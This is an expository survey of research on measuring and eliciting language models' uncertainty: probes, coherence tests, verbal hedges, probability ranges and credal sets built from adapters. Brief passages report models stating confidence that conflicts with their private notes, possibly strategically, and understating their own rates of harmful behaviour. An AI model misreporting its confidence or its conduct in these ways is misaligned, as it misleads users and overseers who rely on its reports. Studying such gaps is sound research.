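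Training might teach models to do this without sampling. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models to add hedges that match the variability of their answers, without changing the answers. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut from such training, like hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure.

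### Activations read by a probe

Other researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a *probe*, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. Probes often predict this better than the model's stated confidence does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 9.3 points, compared with 4.4 for a probe's. Forecasts that the model stated with 93 percent confidence were right only 70 percent of the time. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains it covered.

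As Yamin and colleagues note, a probe learns from correct answers that researchers supply, so its output contains outside information. A probe's better estimate therefore doesn't show that the model has the same estimate internally and exaggerates when it reports its confidence. Similarly, a poker player can learn to read an opponent's hand from a twitch that doesn't express the opponent's opinion of the hand. The result also depends on the training questions. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe can't learn to recognize uncertainty from questions the model answers easily or has memorized.

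A model may also contain more than one signal that could count as its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one probe to predict a model's stated confidence and another to predict its accuracy. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). An overconfident report is faithful but mistaken if the first signal is the model's belief, and unfaithful if the second is. These results don't show which signal is the belief, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) cautions that being able to read a state from activations does not mean the state predicts behavior.

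A probe of this kind gives one number per answer, so it will make any belief look precise. Evidence of imprecision might come from several probes that predict equally well overall but give different probabilities for the same match, such as 30 and 50 percent. Researchers would have to check whether the disagreement persists with more training data, because otherwise it might reflect the limits of the probes.

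### Choices and unreported information

The third candidate is whatever best explains the model's choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts to elicit probabilities, ratings or decisions. Some decision prompts specified a bet or how bad one kind of error was relative to another.

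Smolin and Wilder inferred one number per case from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that such models have a fairly stable state to report, at least for decisions like these. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

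A range takes two numbers to describe, and adding the second brought no detectable improvement. This is only weak evidence that the models' beliefs are precise, because the prompts gave a range little chance to show. In Walley's theory, an agent with imprecise beliefs refuses both sides of a bet at some prices. If a prompt forces a choice between acting and not acting, an observer can fit a single number to whichever the agent does consistently. A better test would let the model decline both sides of a bet and check whether it did so over a stable range of prices.

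Yamin and colleagues use a model's decisions to test the third standard, whether its stated probability leaves anything out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease and treats half of them. If 40 percent of the treated patients turn out to have it, but only 20 percent of the others, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probability did not. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps in medical diagnosis tasks, though they were small for the strongest models. Passing the test does not prove honesty, since an agent that states random numbers and acts at random also passes.

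A model's stated confidence may also reflect its readiness to commit to an answer rather than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. Such a report could match a real internal state and still mislead a user who takes it for the probability that the answer is true.

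### Whether confidences behave like probabilities

If a model's confidences come from a single precise belief state, they should obey the rules of probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces a benchmark called CoherenceBench to test this. Confidence should be at least as high for a logically easier question, such as the decade of an event, as for a harder one, such as its year. Models gave the easier question a lower confidence 31 percent of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these violations unchanged.

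In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, the same researchers trained a model to avoid *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets at the model's stated probabilities that together lose money whatever happens. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of these guaranteed losses in forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00 and 38.33 percent to two adjacent ranges of returns, which sum to 78.33 percent, but gave 81.67 percent to the combined range. A trader could buy bets on the two parts, sell a bet on the whole, and keep the difference whatever the return. Across 15 models, average incoherence varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

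More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This need not contradict Matta and colleagues, who suggest that calibration is unrelated to coherence, because Andrews and Sarkar compared different models, while Matta and colleagues studied the effect of adjusting a model's confidence. A stronger model may be both more accurate and more coherent even if calibration methods don't improve coherence.

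A model that gives incoherent point estimates may still have a belief. For example, its range might be 30 to 50 percent for a home win and 50 to 70 percent for a home loss. If it had to choose a single number for each in separate conversations, it might give 35 and 55, which are both within range but add up to only 90. Reporting the ranges would remove this contradiction. If the ranges also contradicted each other, imprecision would not explain the incoherence.

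### Confidence in a model's own answers

A model's reported confidence in an answer should also not depend on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and asked how confident they were that it was right. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the confidence measure. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

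The researchers put each of the four options in turn into the model's part of the conversation, so at least three were wrong and the model hadn't worked out any of them. It therefore lacked the good reason people often have to trust an answer they worked out themselves. Its confidence was also better calibrated when the answer seemed to come from the user. Unless the apparent source of the answer changes what the model believes about the question, at most one of the two confidence reports can match its state.

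Self-reports about behavior have a similar bias. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. The answers about the generic agent predicted the models' actual behavior at least as well as the answers about themselves. Anyone eliciting ranges from a model could therefore try asking about an answer without saying whose it is.

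Models' reports also conflict in debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, all now well behind the frontier, argue in pairs and privately bet from 0 to 100 on their chance of winning. Average confidence rose from 73 percent after the opening speeches to 83 percent at the end. In 62 percent of debates, both sides finished at 75 percent or higher, though their chances can't add up to more than 100. Even when models faced copies of themselves and had been told their chance was exactly 50 percent, their average confidence rose from 50 to 57.

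The models also wrote private notes explaining their bets. When the notes included a number, it conflicted with the bet in 9.4 percent of cases in debates between different models, 17.6 percent in debates between copies with private bets, and 20.4 percent when copies could see each other's bets. Prasad and Nguyen take the last figure as a sign of strategic reporting, but it is only slightly higher than the figure for private bets, and only 40 to 50 percent of the notes contained a number. A conflict shows that at least one of the two reports is unfaithful, but since the model wrote the notes too, it doesn't show that the notes reveal the true belief.

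### Whether there is a belief to report

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most measures of a model's uncertainty are just "unsupervised clustering". One popular measure, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread. A model that gives the same false answer every time produces a single group and so appears certain. Chen and colleagues conclude that such measures capture how consistent a model's output is, not whether it is correct.

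Three measures of uncertainty were compared on the same model and questions. For any two measures, only 8 to 22 percent of the questions in either one's most uncertain tenth were in both. If all three measured the same underlying belief state well, they should have agreed more often.

A more basic objection is that a model has no beliefs, so a reported range has nothing to match. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive, because statistical patterns in language might explain the abilities cited as evidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief, and accepts that models may contain nothing that meets them.

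One reply is to judge uncertainty reports by how useful they are. A weather program has no opinion about rain, but people can check its percentages against the weather and use them to decide whether to take an umbrella. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about safety. They grant that measuring a model's belief is useful for research, but argue that a score that faithfully reports confidence in a false answer does not protect the user.

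This reply preserves the second standard and much of the third but gives up the first. That is a loss, because the first standard distinguishes a model that is sincerely wrong, which needs better information, from one that misreports what it has worked out, which needs different training. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest the distinction is worth keeping for capable models, at least in simple decisions.

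If we judge ranges by their use, we can also test them without a theory of belief. A researcher could ask a model for a range, show it new evidence, and ask again. Wide ranges, like the one for the unknown match, should usually move further than narrow ones, like the one for the well-tested coin. If widths predicted these changes, users could rely on them to decide when to look for more information before acting.

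## Asking a language model for lower and upper probabilities

The simplest way to get a probability range from a language model is to ask for one. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, wrote prompts for this and tested them mainly on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted to separate two reasons for doubt that a single probability mixes together. A question may have several acceptable answers, so that even a fully informed model can't be sure which one the user has in mind, or it may have one right answer that the model doesn't know.

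AI researchers usually call questions of the first sort "ambiguous", but "multi-answer" is a better name because it avoids confusion with ambiguity about probabilities. The paper's example is "Which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup?", with England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India as the options. England and Wales hosted it together. A model that knows this might report 50 percent for each, but so might a model that has no idea which of the two was the host.

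### Prompts for prices, ranges and possibilities

The first prompt elicits betting prices, following de Finetti. For each answer, the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is correct. The prices must be nonnegative and add up to exactly $1. A program checks both conditions and repeats the prompt if either fails. The result is an ordinary set of point reports. Yang and colleagues summarize it by its entropy, which is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 bit if two answers have 50 percent each.

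The second prompt asks for a range of probabilities for each answer. The lower probability is the smallest the model considers "plausible", and the upper probability is the largest it considers "defensible". The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1, since no probability distribution could then satisfy them all. For the same reason, the upper probabilities should add up to at least 1. The researchers state this second condition but don't check it, because their score for a whole question uses only the lower probabilities.

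With the third prompt, the researchers elicit a possibility function by asking the model how possible each answer is, and how possible it is that the right answer isn't on the list. They rescale the numbers so that the largest is 1, and use the second-largest as the uncertainty score. If England and Wales both get 0.9 and nothing else gets more than 0.3, the score is 1, the maximum. A model with the information that there were two hosts therefore gets the same score as one with no information about the hosts, though the researchers want to distinguish these cases.

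The cricket question also exposes a problem with the other two prompts. Both ask about the chance that an answer is correct, and a model that knows about the joint hosts could reasonably consider both "England" and "Wales" correct. Each ticket would then be worth $1, and the prices should total $2, which the checks would reject. To pass, the model has to treat the answers as mutually exclusive, perhaps by estimating which one is on the answer sheet. The betting prompt hints at this by mentioning alternative interpretations of the question, but the range prompt doesn't.

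### From ranges to a score

For a single answer, the score is the width of its range. For a whole question, Yang and colleagues want the largest width of any event, including combinations such as "England or India". Ten possible answers have 1,024 combinations, so they use a shortcut:

score = 1 − sum of the lower probabilities

The width of any event, meaning its upper probability minus its lower probability, is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of all the answers. For example, the lower probability of "England or India" is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of England and India. Its upper probability is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the other answers. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives the limit on the width.

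Suppose England and Wales are the only options.

| Range for each country | Sum of lower probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 percent | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20 to 80 percent | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 100 percent | 0 | 1 |

The betting prompt would probably produce prices of 50 cents each in all three cases, with an entropy of 1 bit, so only the ranges show which model has a firm probability of 50%.

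Because the check ignores the upper probabilities, it accepts some impossible reports. A model could pass by giving both countries a range of 20 to 30 percent, although no two numbers in those ranges add up to 100. Its score for the question would be 0.6, while the width for either answer would be only 10 points. This matters because the main tests of accuracy use the width for a single answer, which depends on an unchecked upper probability.

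### Noise and examples in a letter puzzle

It is hard to say how uncertain a model should be about a real question, so the researchers built a puzzle in which they could control how uncertain it should be. The rule is to move each letter 13 places through the alphabet and then bring the last letter to the front. APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. Each output letter also has a fixed probability of appearing in lower case, so the output might be "RnCCY" instead. GPT-5 mini was given a list of examples and had to apply the rule to a new word. The marking ignored case.

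More random lower case increases the number of possible outputs, and the model can't learn to predict which one will appear, but seeing more examples does help it infer the rule. A good measure of the model's uncertainty about the rule should therefore fall as the number of examples rises and not depend on the amount of random lower case.

| | Doubt from plain confidence | Width of the range | Possibility score |
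|---|---|---|---|
| More random lower case, with 80 examples | Rises | Stays about the same | Rises, then levels off |
| More examples, with 25 percent lower case | Stays high | Falls along with errors | Falls |

Here, "plain confidence" is the usual request for a single probability, and doubt is 1 minus that probability. The researchers ran each setting 25 times, using five sets of examples and five random seeds.

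The ranges did not widen when the random lower case made the model less confident, which is the best evidence that they add something to plain confidence. They did narrow when the model saw more examples, so it was not simply giving every answer the same width.

Plain confidence may have been accurate, though. If each letter has a 25 percent chance of being lower case, the most likely version of a four-letter output is all capitals, which has only a 32 percent chance (0.75 to the fourth power). A model that had fully worked out the rule could correctly be 32 percent confident in that exact string, if it thought case mattered, and its answer would still be marked right every time. On this reading, the single number was an accurate measure of two kinds of doubt combined.

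GPT-5 mini may instead have learned that people with a lot of data report narrow ranges, and may narrow its own whenever a prompt contains a long list, regardless of how informative the examples are. Giving it eighty examples that follow contradictory rules would help to test this. If the ranges stayed narrow, they would depend on the length of the list.

### Question answering with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

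Yang and colleagues then tested the prompts on real questions: MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and the single-answer questions from two open-ended sets, MAQA and AmbigQA. They used 200 questions from each set and repeated every experiment five times.

The measure was *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The "top four" prompt in the table asks for four candidate answers with probabilities, but only the first answer's probability counts.

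| | Plain confidence | Top four | Range | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.678 |

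The range prompt had the best average rank of the ten methods in the researchers' table, partly because it was never far behind. Ranks don't show how small some of the gaps are. Ranges and plain confidence are about level on GPT-5, but on Gemini, ranges improve on plain confidence by between 0.04 and 0.05 on every set.

Some of that improvement may come from making the model consider several answers. The top-four prompt, which doesn't ask for ranges, produced more than half of the gain on MMLU-Pro but almost none on AmbigQA. Gemini's results are also sensitive to wording. Asking it to reason before stating a single confidence lowered its MMLU-Pro score to 0.683, so switching between point prompts can shift the result by more than switching from plain confidence to ranges did. Still, asking for ranges took about as much compute as the other single prompts and much less than methods that sample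 many answers.

AUROC only measures how well the width of a range separates right answers from wrong ones. It would stay the same if every range were half as wide or 20 points lower. A model that gave "40 to 45" for every right answer and "40 to 80" for every wrong one would score a perfect 1, even though 40 to 45 is far too low for answers that are always right. The table therefore gives no reason to trust the endpoints.

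It also can't show whether the width is ordinary confidence relabeled. Suppose a model gives one chosen answer "90 to 98" and another "70 to 95". If the upper end always stays near 100, the width is roughly 100 minus the lower end, and the lower end is a cautious confidence. The score for the whole question has the same problem. With lower probabilities of 70, 5, 0 and 0 percent, the score is 0.25, and nearly all the information comes from the 70. On questions with a single right answer, the only doubt is about what the model knows, so a good width and a good confidence should rank the answers similarly.

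The letter puzzle avoids this problem by varying the two kinds of doubt separately. With real questions, a researcher could similarly compare answers that have the same plain confidence and check whether those with wider ranges are wrong more often. The coin and the unknown match would be an even simpler test.

The researchers also used multi-answer questions, for which they had reference distributions estimated from how often questions and answers appear together in a large body of text. A model presumably knew less the further its own distribution was from the reference. Scores from the range prompt followed this gap more closely than plain confidence did. This test comes closer to what a width should measure, but text frequencies are a rough guide to the truth, and the comparison again concerned only ranking.

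The betting prompt was best at detecting which questions had several answers, ahead of asking the model outright whether the question was ambiguous. Plain confidence can help with a related task, however. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary details from 539 clear questions. Three small open models nearly always picked an interpretation and answered anyway. When the researchers mixed these questions with the clear ones, stated confidence was the best kind of signal for picking out replies to distrust in one model, and the second best in another. But it didn't show whether an application should look something up or ask the user what they meant.

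Yang and colleagues also multiplied the entropy of the betting prices by the uncertainty score from the ranges, to find errors when both kinds of doubt are present. The product beat the other methods on AmbigQA, but it fails in the cricket example. A model that gives England and Wales exactly 50 percent each has a range score of 0, so the product is 0, as it would be for a model certain of a single answer. Yet the evenly split model would be wrong about half the time, since the test accepts only one reference answer.

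Yang and colleagues presented the method in August 2026, and there appears to be no published replication. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025 and are well behind the best current models. *Probability is Not Enough*, a comparison from September 2026, included three ways to ask a model for its uncertainty in words, and all three produced single probabilities.

### Uncertainty words

Models can already express imprecision without ranges by writing "likely" or "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17 to 89 percent. But that spread mostly reflects disagreement about what the word means, which is the problem Manski objected to, and it doesn't show whether any one speaker holds an imprecise belief.

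*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, to convert 11 expressions of probability, such as "possible", into numbers. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave somewhat higher numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent in studies of people. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" in the usual human sense will therefore tend to underestimate the probability the model attaches to the word.

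The researchers also had models choose a word for a number and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models had average errors above 25, which is the error they would get by always answering 50. Good models thus lose little precision by using words, as long as the reader interprets the words the same way.

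A model's use of a word may differ from the meaning it gives when asked. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models include uncertainty phrases in their answers, then found the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. The table compares some of these values for GPT-4o on science questions with people's average ratings.

| Phrase | People | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
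|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The value of zero fitted to "likely" suggests that the few GPT-4o answers containing the word were mostly wrong, since the model surely doesn't use it to mean "impossible". The procedure had only 300 training questions from each set. The fitted values are better evidence of how accurate the model is when it hedges than of what it means by its words. On a set of arithmetic problems, using the human ratings to interpret GPT-4o's phrases ranked its answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. Using the fitted values instead raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

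Some prompts assign a fixed probability range to each phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered models ten phrases, each covering 10 percentage points, such as "likely" for 60 to 70 percent. This gives the model and the reader the same definition of each phrase, and the reply is formally a probability range. But the researcher sets the width, so the model can't report a wider range, such as 15 to 85 percent.

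Petridis and colleagues asked for one number per word, which places the word on the probability scale but doesn't show the range it covers. Asking for the lowest and highest probabilities each word can describe would show that range. Even then, words would not be a good substitute for ranges, because a model can call an outcome "likely" both when its estimate is precisely 70 percent and when it can only place the probability somewhere above 50 percent.

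### Survey probes put to models

Researchers have tried only some of the dementia module's questions with models.

| Question in the survey | Closest test with models |
|---|---|
| A range as the first answer | The range prompt |
| A range after a number | Five weighted estimates after a number |
| "Was that exact, or were you rounding?" | A question about whether stated confidence matches internal confidence |
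| A single number after a range | No known test |

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five probabilities for the same statement, each with a weight, which amounts to asking for a second-order probability distribution. The models included some of the most recent, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen birdwatcher and judged the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.9 percent, and its answer as a single probability was 2 percent.

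Asking for the distribution did not reliably improve the average. On problems with a calculable answer, it increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 1 point and slightly reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's. A later experiment measured the effects of requesting weights and using them separately. Requesting weights raised the average error by 2.75 points, while using them instead of a simple average changed it by 0.05. So the way a researcher asks for a second-order distribution can change the estimates themselves.

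In another test, Jhang told the model that an outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 10 points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4 points. The first result suggests that asking for several numbers can lead a model to spread them out even when the answer is certain. Asking for a lower and an upper probability could do the same, just as the survey's probes may have created some of the ranges they recorded.

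In a small pilot, Jhang asked for a single number first, then for five estimates in ascending order. GPT-4o mini's average error was 10.9 points for a single number alone, 19.3 for five estimates alone, and 7.3 when the number came first. Qwen3-8B also did best with the number first. Each condition had only four results, which is too few to recommend asking for the number first.

A range given after a number is hard to interpret. In the dementia module, survey respondents who gave a number first often followed it with a range that excluded it. A model still has its number in its context when it writes the range, so it may just add and subtract 10. Its answers would then look more consistent than the respondents' answers, but they wouldn't be better evidence of an imprecise belief.

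Models round their confidence reports often enough to justify the survey's question about rounding. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that 94 percent of GPT-5.2's confidence reports and 97 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were multiples of five. Gemini reported a confidence of 100 in 68 percent of cases, but only 79 percent of those answers were right.

Dai and Wang also had models report confidence on unusual scales, such as 0 to 73, where 90 percent is about 66 and 80 percent is about 58. Still, 77 percent of GPT-5.2's reports and 82 percent of Gemini's were multiples of five. This looks more like a preference for familiar numerals than rounding of a more exact belief. If the same preference affects the ends of a range, a model that answers "30 to 50" may have picked the nearest familiar numbers. For all seven models tested, confidence reported on a scale from 0 to 20, where each step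 is five percentage points, separated right from wrong answers slightly better than confidence reported on the usual scale.

It isn't clear that a model could answer the survey's question about rounding. The nearest attempt is in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which showed a model its own answer and asked how confident it was that the confidence it expressed matched its "true internal confidence". This question is about how faithful the report is. A model could be sure of that and still have no precise probability, so its reply can't be used in place of a range.

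Follow-up questions could also change the belief they are meant to clarify. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated higher confidence when approval, criticism or even irrelevant remarks were added to a prompt. "Was that exact?" could act as mild criticism. A researcher who used it would need a comparison group of conversations with an unrelated follow-up, to measure how much the numbers move regardless of what the follow-up asks.

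The survey's example ranges, which many respondents seem to have repeated, are probably the riskiest part to copy. The range prompt printed by Yang and colleagues contains no example range. If someone added one, its effect might depend on how sure the model was. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which confident models resisted misleading numbers and less confident models remained susceptible to them, whether or not their answers were right. In that case, an example range would most distort the uncertain answers, which are the ones where ranges are supposed to be useful.

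Strong recent models may resist anchoring better. Jhang showed models a random number that was either 1.5 times the true value of some quantity or the true value divided by 1.5, and measured how far their estimates followed it, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning completely. The average was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but 0.95 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, which made the number easy to ignore. The questions were also about facts in the world, and a model asked for the ends of its own probability range has no such fact to recall.

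A researcher can ask a model for a range first in one conversation and a number first in a fresh one, with different example ranges or none. Giustinelli and colleagues couldn't test both orders on the same person, who would remember the earlier answer. Comparing the model's replies question by question would show, with fairly little effort, how much of its range comes from the wording of the request.

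## Building a set of probabilities from several models or runs

The wording of a request can affect the range a model gives. One way researchers avoid this is to collect precise probabilities from several predictors and use the lowest and highest as the ends of the range. The predictors can be different models, variants of one model, or repeated runs of the same model. Their distributions, together with all weighted averages of them, form a credal set.

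### What averaging discards

Most systems that combine predictors average their predictions. Suppose the predictors in two panels of five each estimate the chance that the home team will win a match that can't end in a draw.

| | Individual probabilities | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split panel | 80, 80, 80, 5, 5 | 50% | 5 to 80% |
| Even panel | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | exactly 50% |

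The averages are the same, but no predictor on the split panel gives the teams even odds. Three favor the home team and two give it almost no chance, so some must be missing or misreading evidence, and a user could try to find out which. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same contrast for classifiers and notes that a user should be uncertain in both cases, though for different reasons.

A range also discards how many predictors gave each estimate. If four predictors gave 80 and one gave 5, the range would be 5 to 80 and the average would be 65. If one gave 80 and four gave 5, the range would be the same, but the average would be 20. Someone who trusts all five equally could preserve these counts by treating the estimates as a second-order distribution, but for a single bet that distribution reduces to its average.

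### Five adapters and interval dominance

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built credal sets from a single base model and used them to decide when the model should answer. They trained five *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. Each adapter learned from its own random resample of the same training questions, began from its own starting point, and changed different parts of the network. The training data give little reason to prefer one training setup to another, so the researchers treat the results as five plausible versions of the model.

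An option's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any adapter gives it. Under a rule called *interval dominance*, the model gives a single answer only if one option's lower probability exceeds every other option's upper probability. Otherwise it returns all the options whose upper probability is at least as high as the largest lower probability. Here is an invented question with three options and all figures in percent.

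| Option | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 | Lower | Upper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 65 | 30 | 75 | 30 | 75 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 28 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

The largest lower probability is A's, at 30 percent. The rule keeps B, whose upper probability is 60 percent, and drops C, whose upper probability is only 20 percent. The model therefore returns "A or B", whereas a model using the average would answer A. Without the fourth adapter, A would have a range of 60 to 75 percent and B a range of 15 to 30 percent, and the model would answer A.

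Interval dominance is a cautious rule. Suppose one adapter gives A, B and C probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 percent, and another gives them 40, 30 and 30. A is the most probable option under both adapters and under every weighted average of the two, but its lower probability of 40 is below B's upper probability of 45, so the rule keeps both A and B. A less cautious rule, E-admissibility, keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution in the set, which here would leave only A. Interval dominance needs only the two ends of each range, not the full distributions that E-admissibility requires, so it would also work with ranges given in a model's output.

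For open-ended questions, adapters can give very different probabilities to the same answer because they write it differently. In one example, a passage describes families preparing special meals for Diwali, and the question asks what they make. One adapter gave a 3 percent chance that the answer would begin with "special", and another gave 94 percent, mainly because they differed in whether they capitalized the word. The researchers therefore generate likely answers from the adapters and group those that mean the same thing. Any probability left for other answers counts toward every upper probability, because those answers could mean anything. After grouping, every adapter gave "special food" and its variants at least 78 percent, and the model answered correctly.

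### How often the model answers

Manchingal and colleagues tested three small open models on two sets of 500 multiple-choice science questions. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the average of the same five adapters when it answered the same share of questions, starting with those where its confidence was highest.

| Test and model | Questions answered | Right, interval dominance | Right, average |
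|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B | 88% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The models answered 73 to 91 percent of the questions and got more than 90 percent of those right. But this was never more than 1.7 points better than averaging the five adapters, so most of the accuracy comes from having five adapters, not from treating them as a credal set. Similarly, on open-ended questions, the list of surviving options included the right answer only as often as an equally long list of the average's top answers.

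The rule adds a way to decide how many questions to answer and how many options to list without tuning a threshold. In practice, it behaves almost as if it had a threshold of 50 percent. If every adapter gives option A more than 50 percent, they all give every other option less than 50 percent, so A always dominates. An option can also dominate when some adapters give it less than 50 percent, but this seldom happened. On 2,250 open-ended questions, the rule's decision differed from "answer if the lower probability is at least 50 percent" only nine times.

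The researchers also tested whether the models would decline to answer more often when the evidence was corrupted. OpenBookQA questions come with a supporting fact, and when the researchers corrupted it, the share of questions the models answered fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent. The models got 89–96 percent of the questions they still answered right, presumably because they could often answer correctly without the fact.

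The effect was larger on CoQA, which asks open-ended questions about a passage. With the right passage, the models answered 31 to 48 percent of the questions, and 91 to 96 percent of those answers were right. With the wrong passage, they answered only 4 to 8 percent, or 37 of 750 questions in total, and about 11 of those answers were right. Abstaining prevented many errors, but when the adapters agreed on an answer with the wrong passage, it was usually wrong.

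### Ranges from other models, repeated runs and stories

Yang and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that models stated, which requires no access to the models' weights. They reused their letter puzzle, in which each letter of the output could randomly appear in lower case. GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano each gave a probability for every output on a shared list. The width of the range across the three models' probabilities predicted whether an output was correct much better than their average did.

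The average was at a disadvantage, though, because the marking ignored case. Every capitalization of the right letters was correct, including the least likely one, which had only a 0.4 percent chance of appearing. If the average accurately gave a correct output a low probability, that would have counted against the average.

Yang and colleagues also asked the same model for its probabilities five times and treated the runs as distinct beliefs. On GPT-5, the resulting scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better than asking for a range did, by up to 0.02 in AUROC. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they did worse, by 0.03 to 0.11. Yang and colleagues did not compare these scores with the average of the same five runs, so it is unclear whether the gain on GPT-5 came from the range or from asking more often.

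Repeated runs differ only in the random choice of tokens, so the spread of their answers is a doubtful measure of how imprecise a model's belief is. A model with a precise belief of 42 percent might write 40 in one run and 45 in the next. Another model, whose evidence supports any probability from 30 to 50 percent, might write 40 every time. At temperature 0 the runs would be practically identical, so the range would shrink to a single number even though the model had no new evidence.

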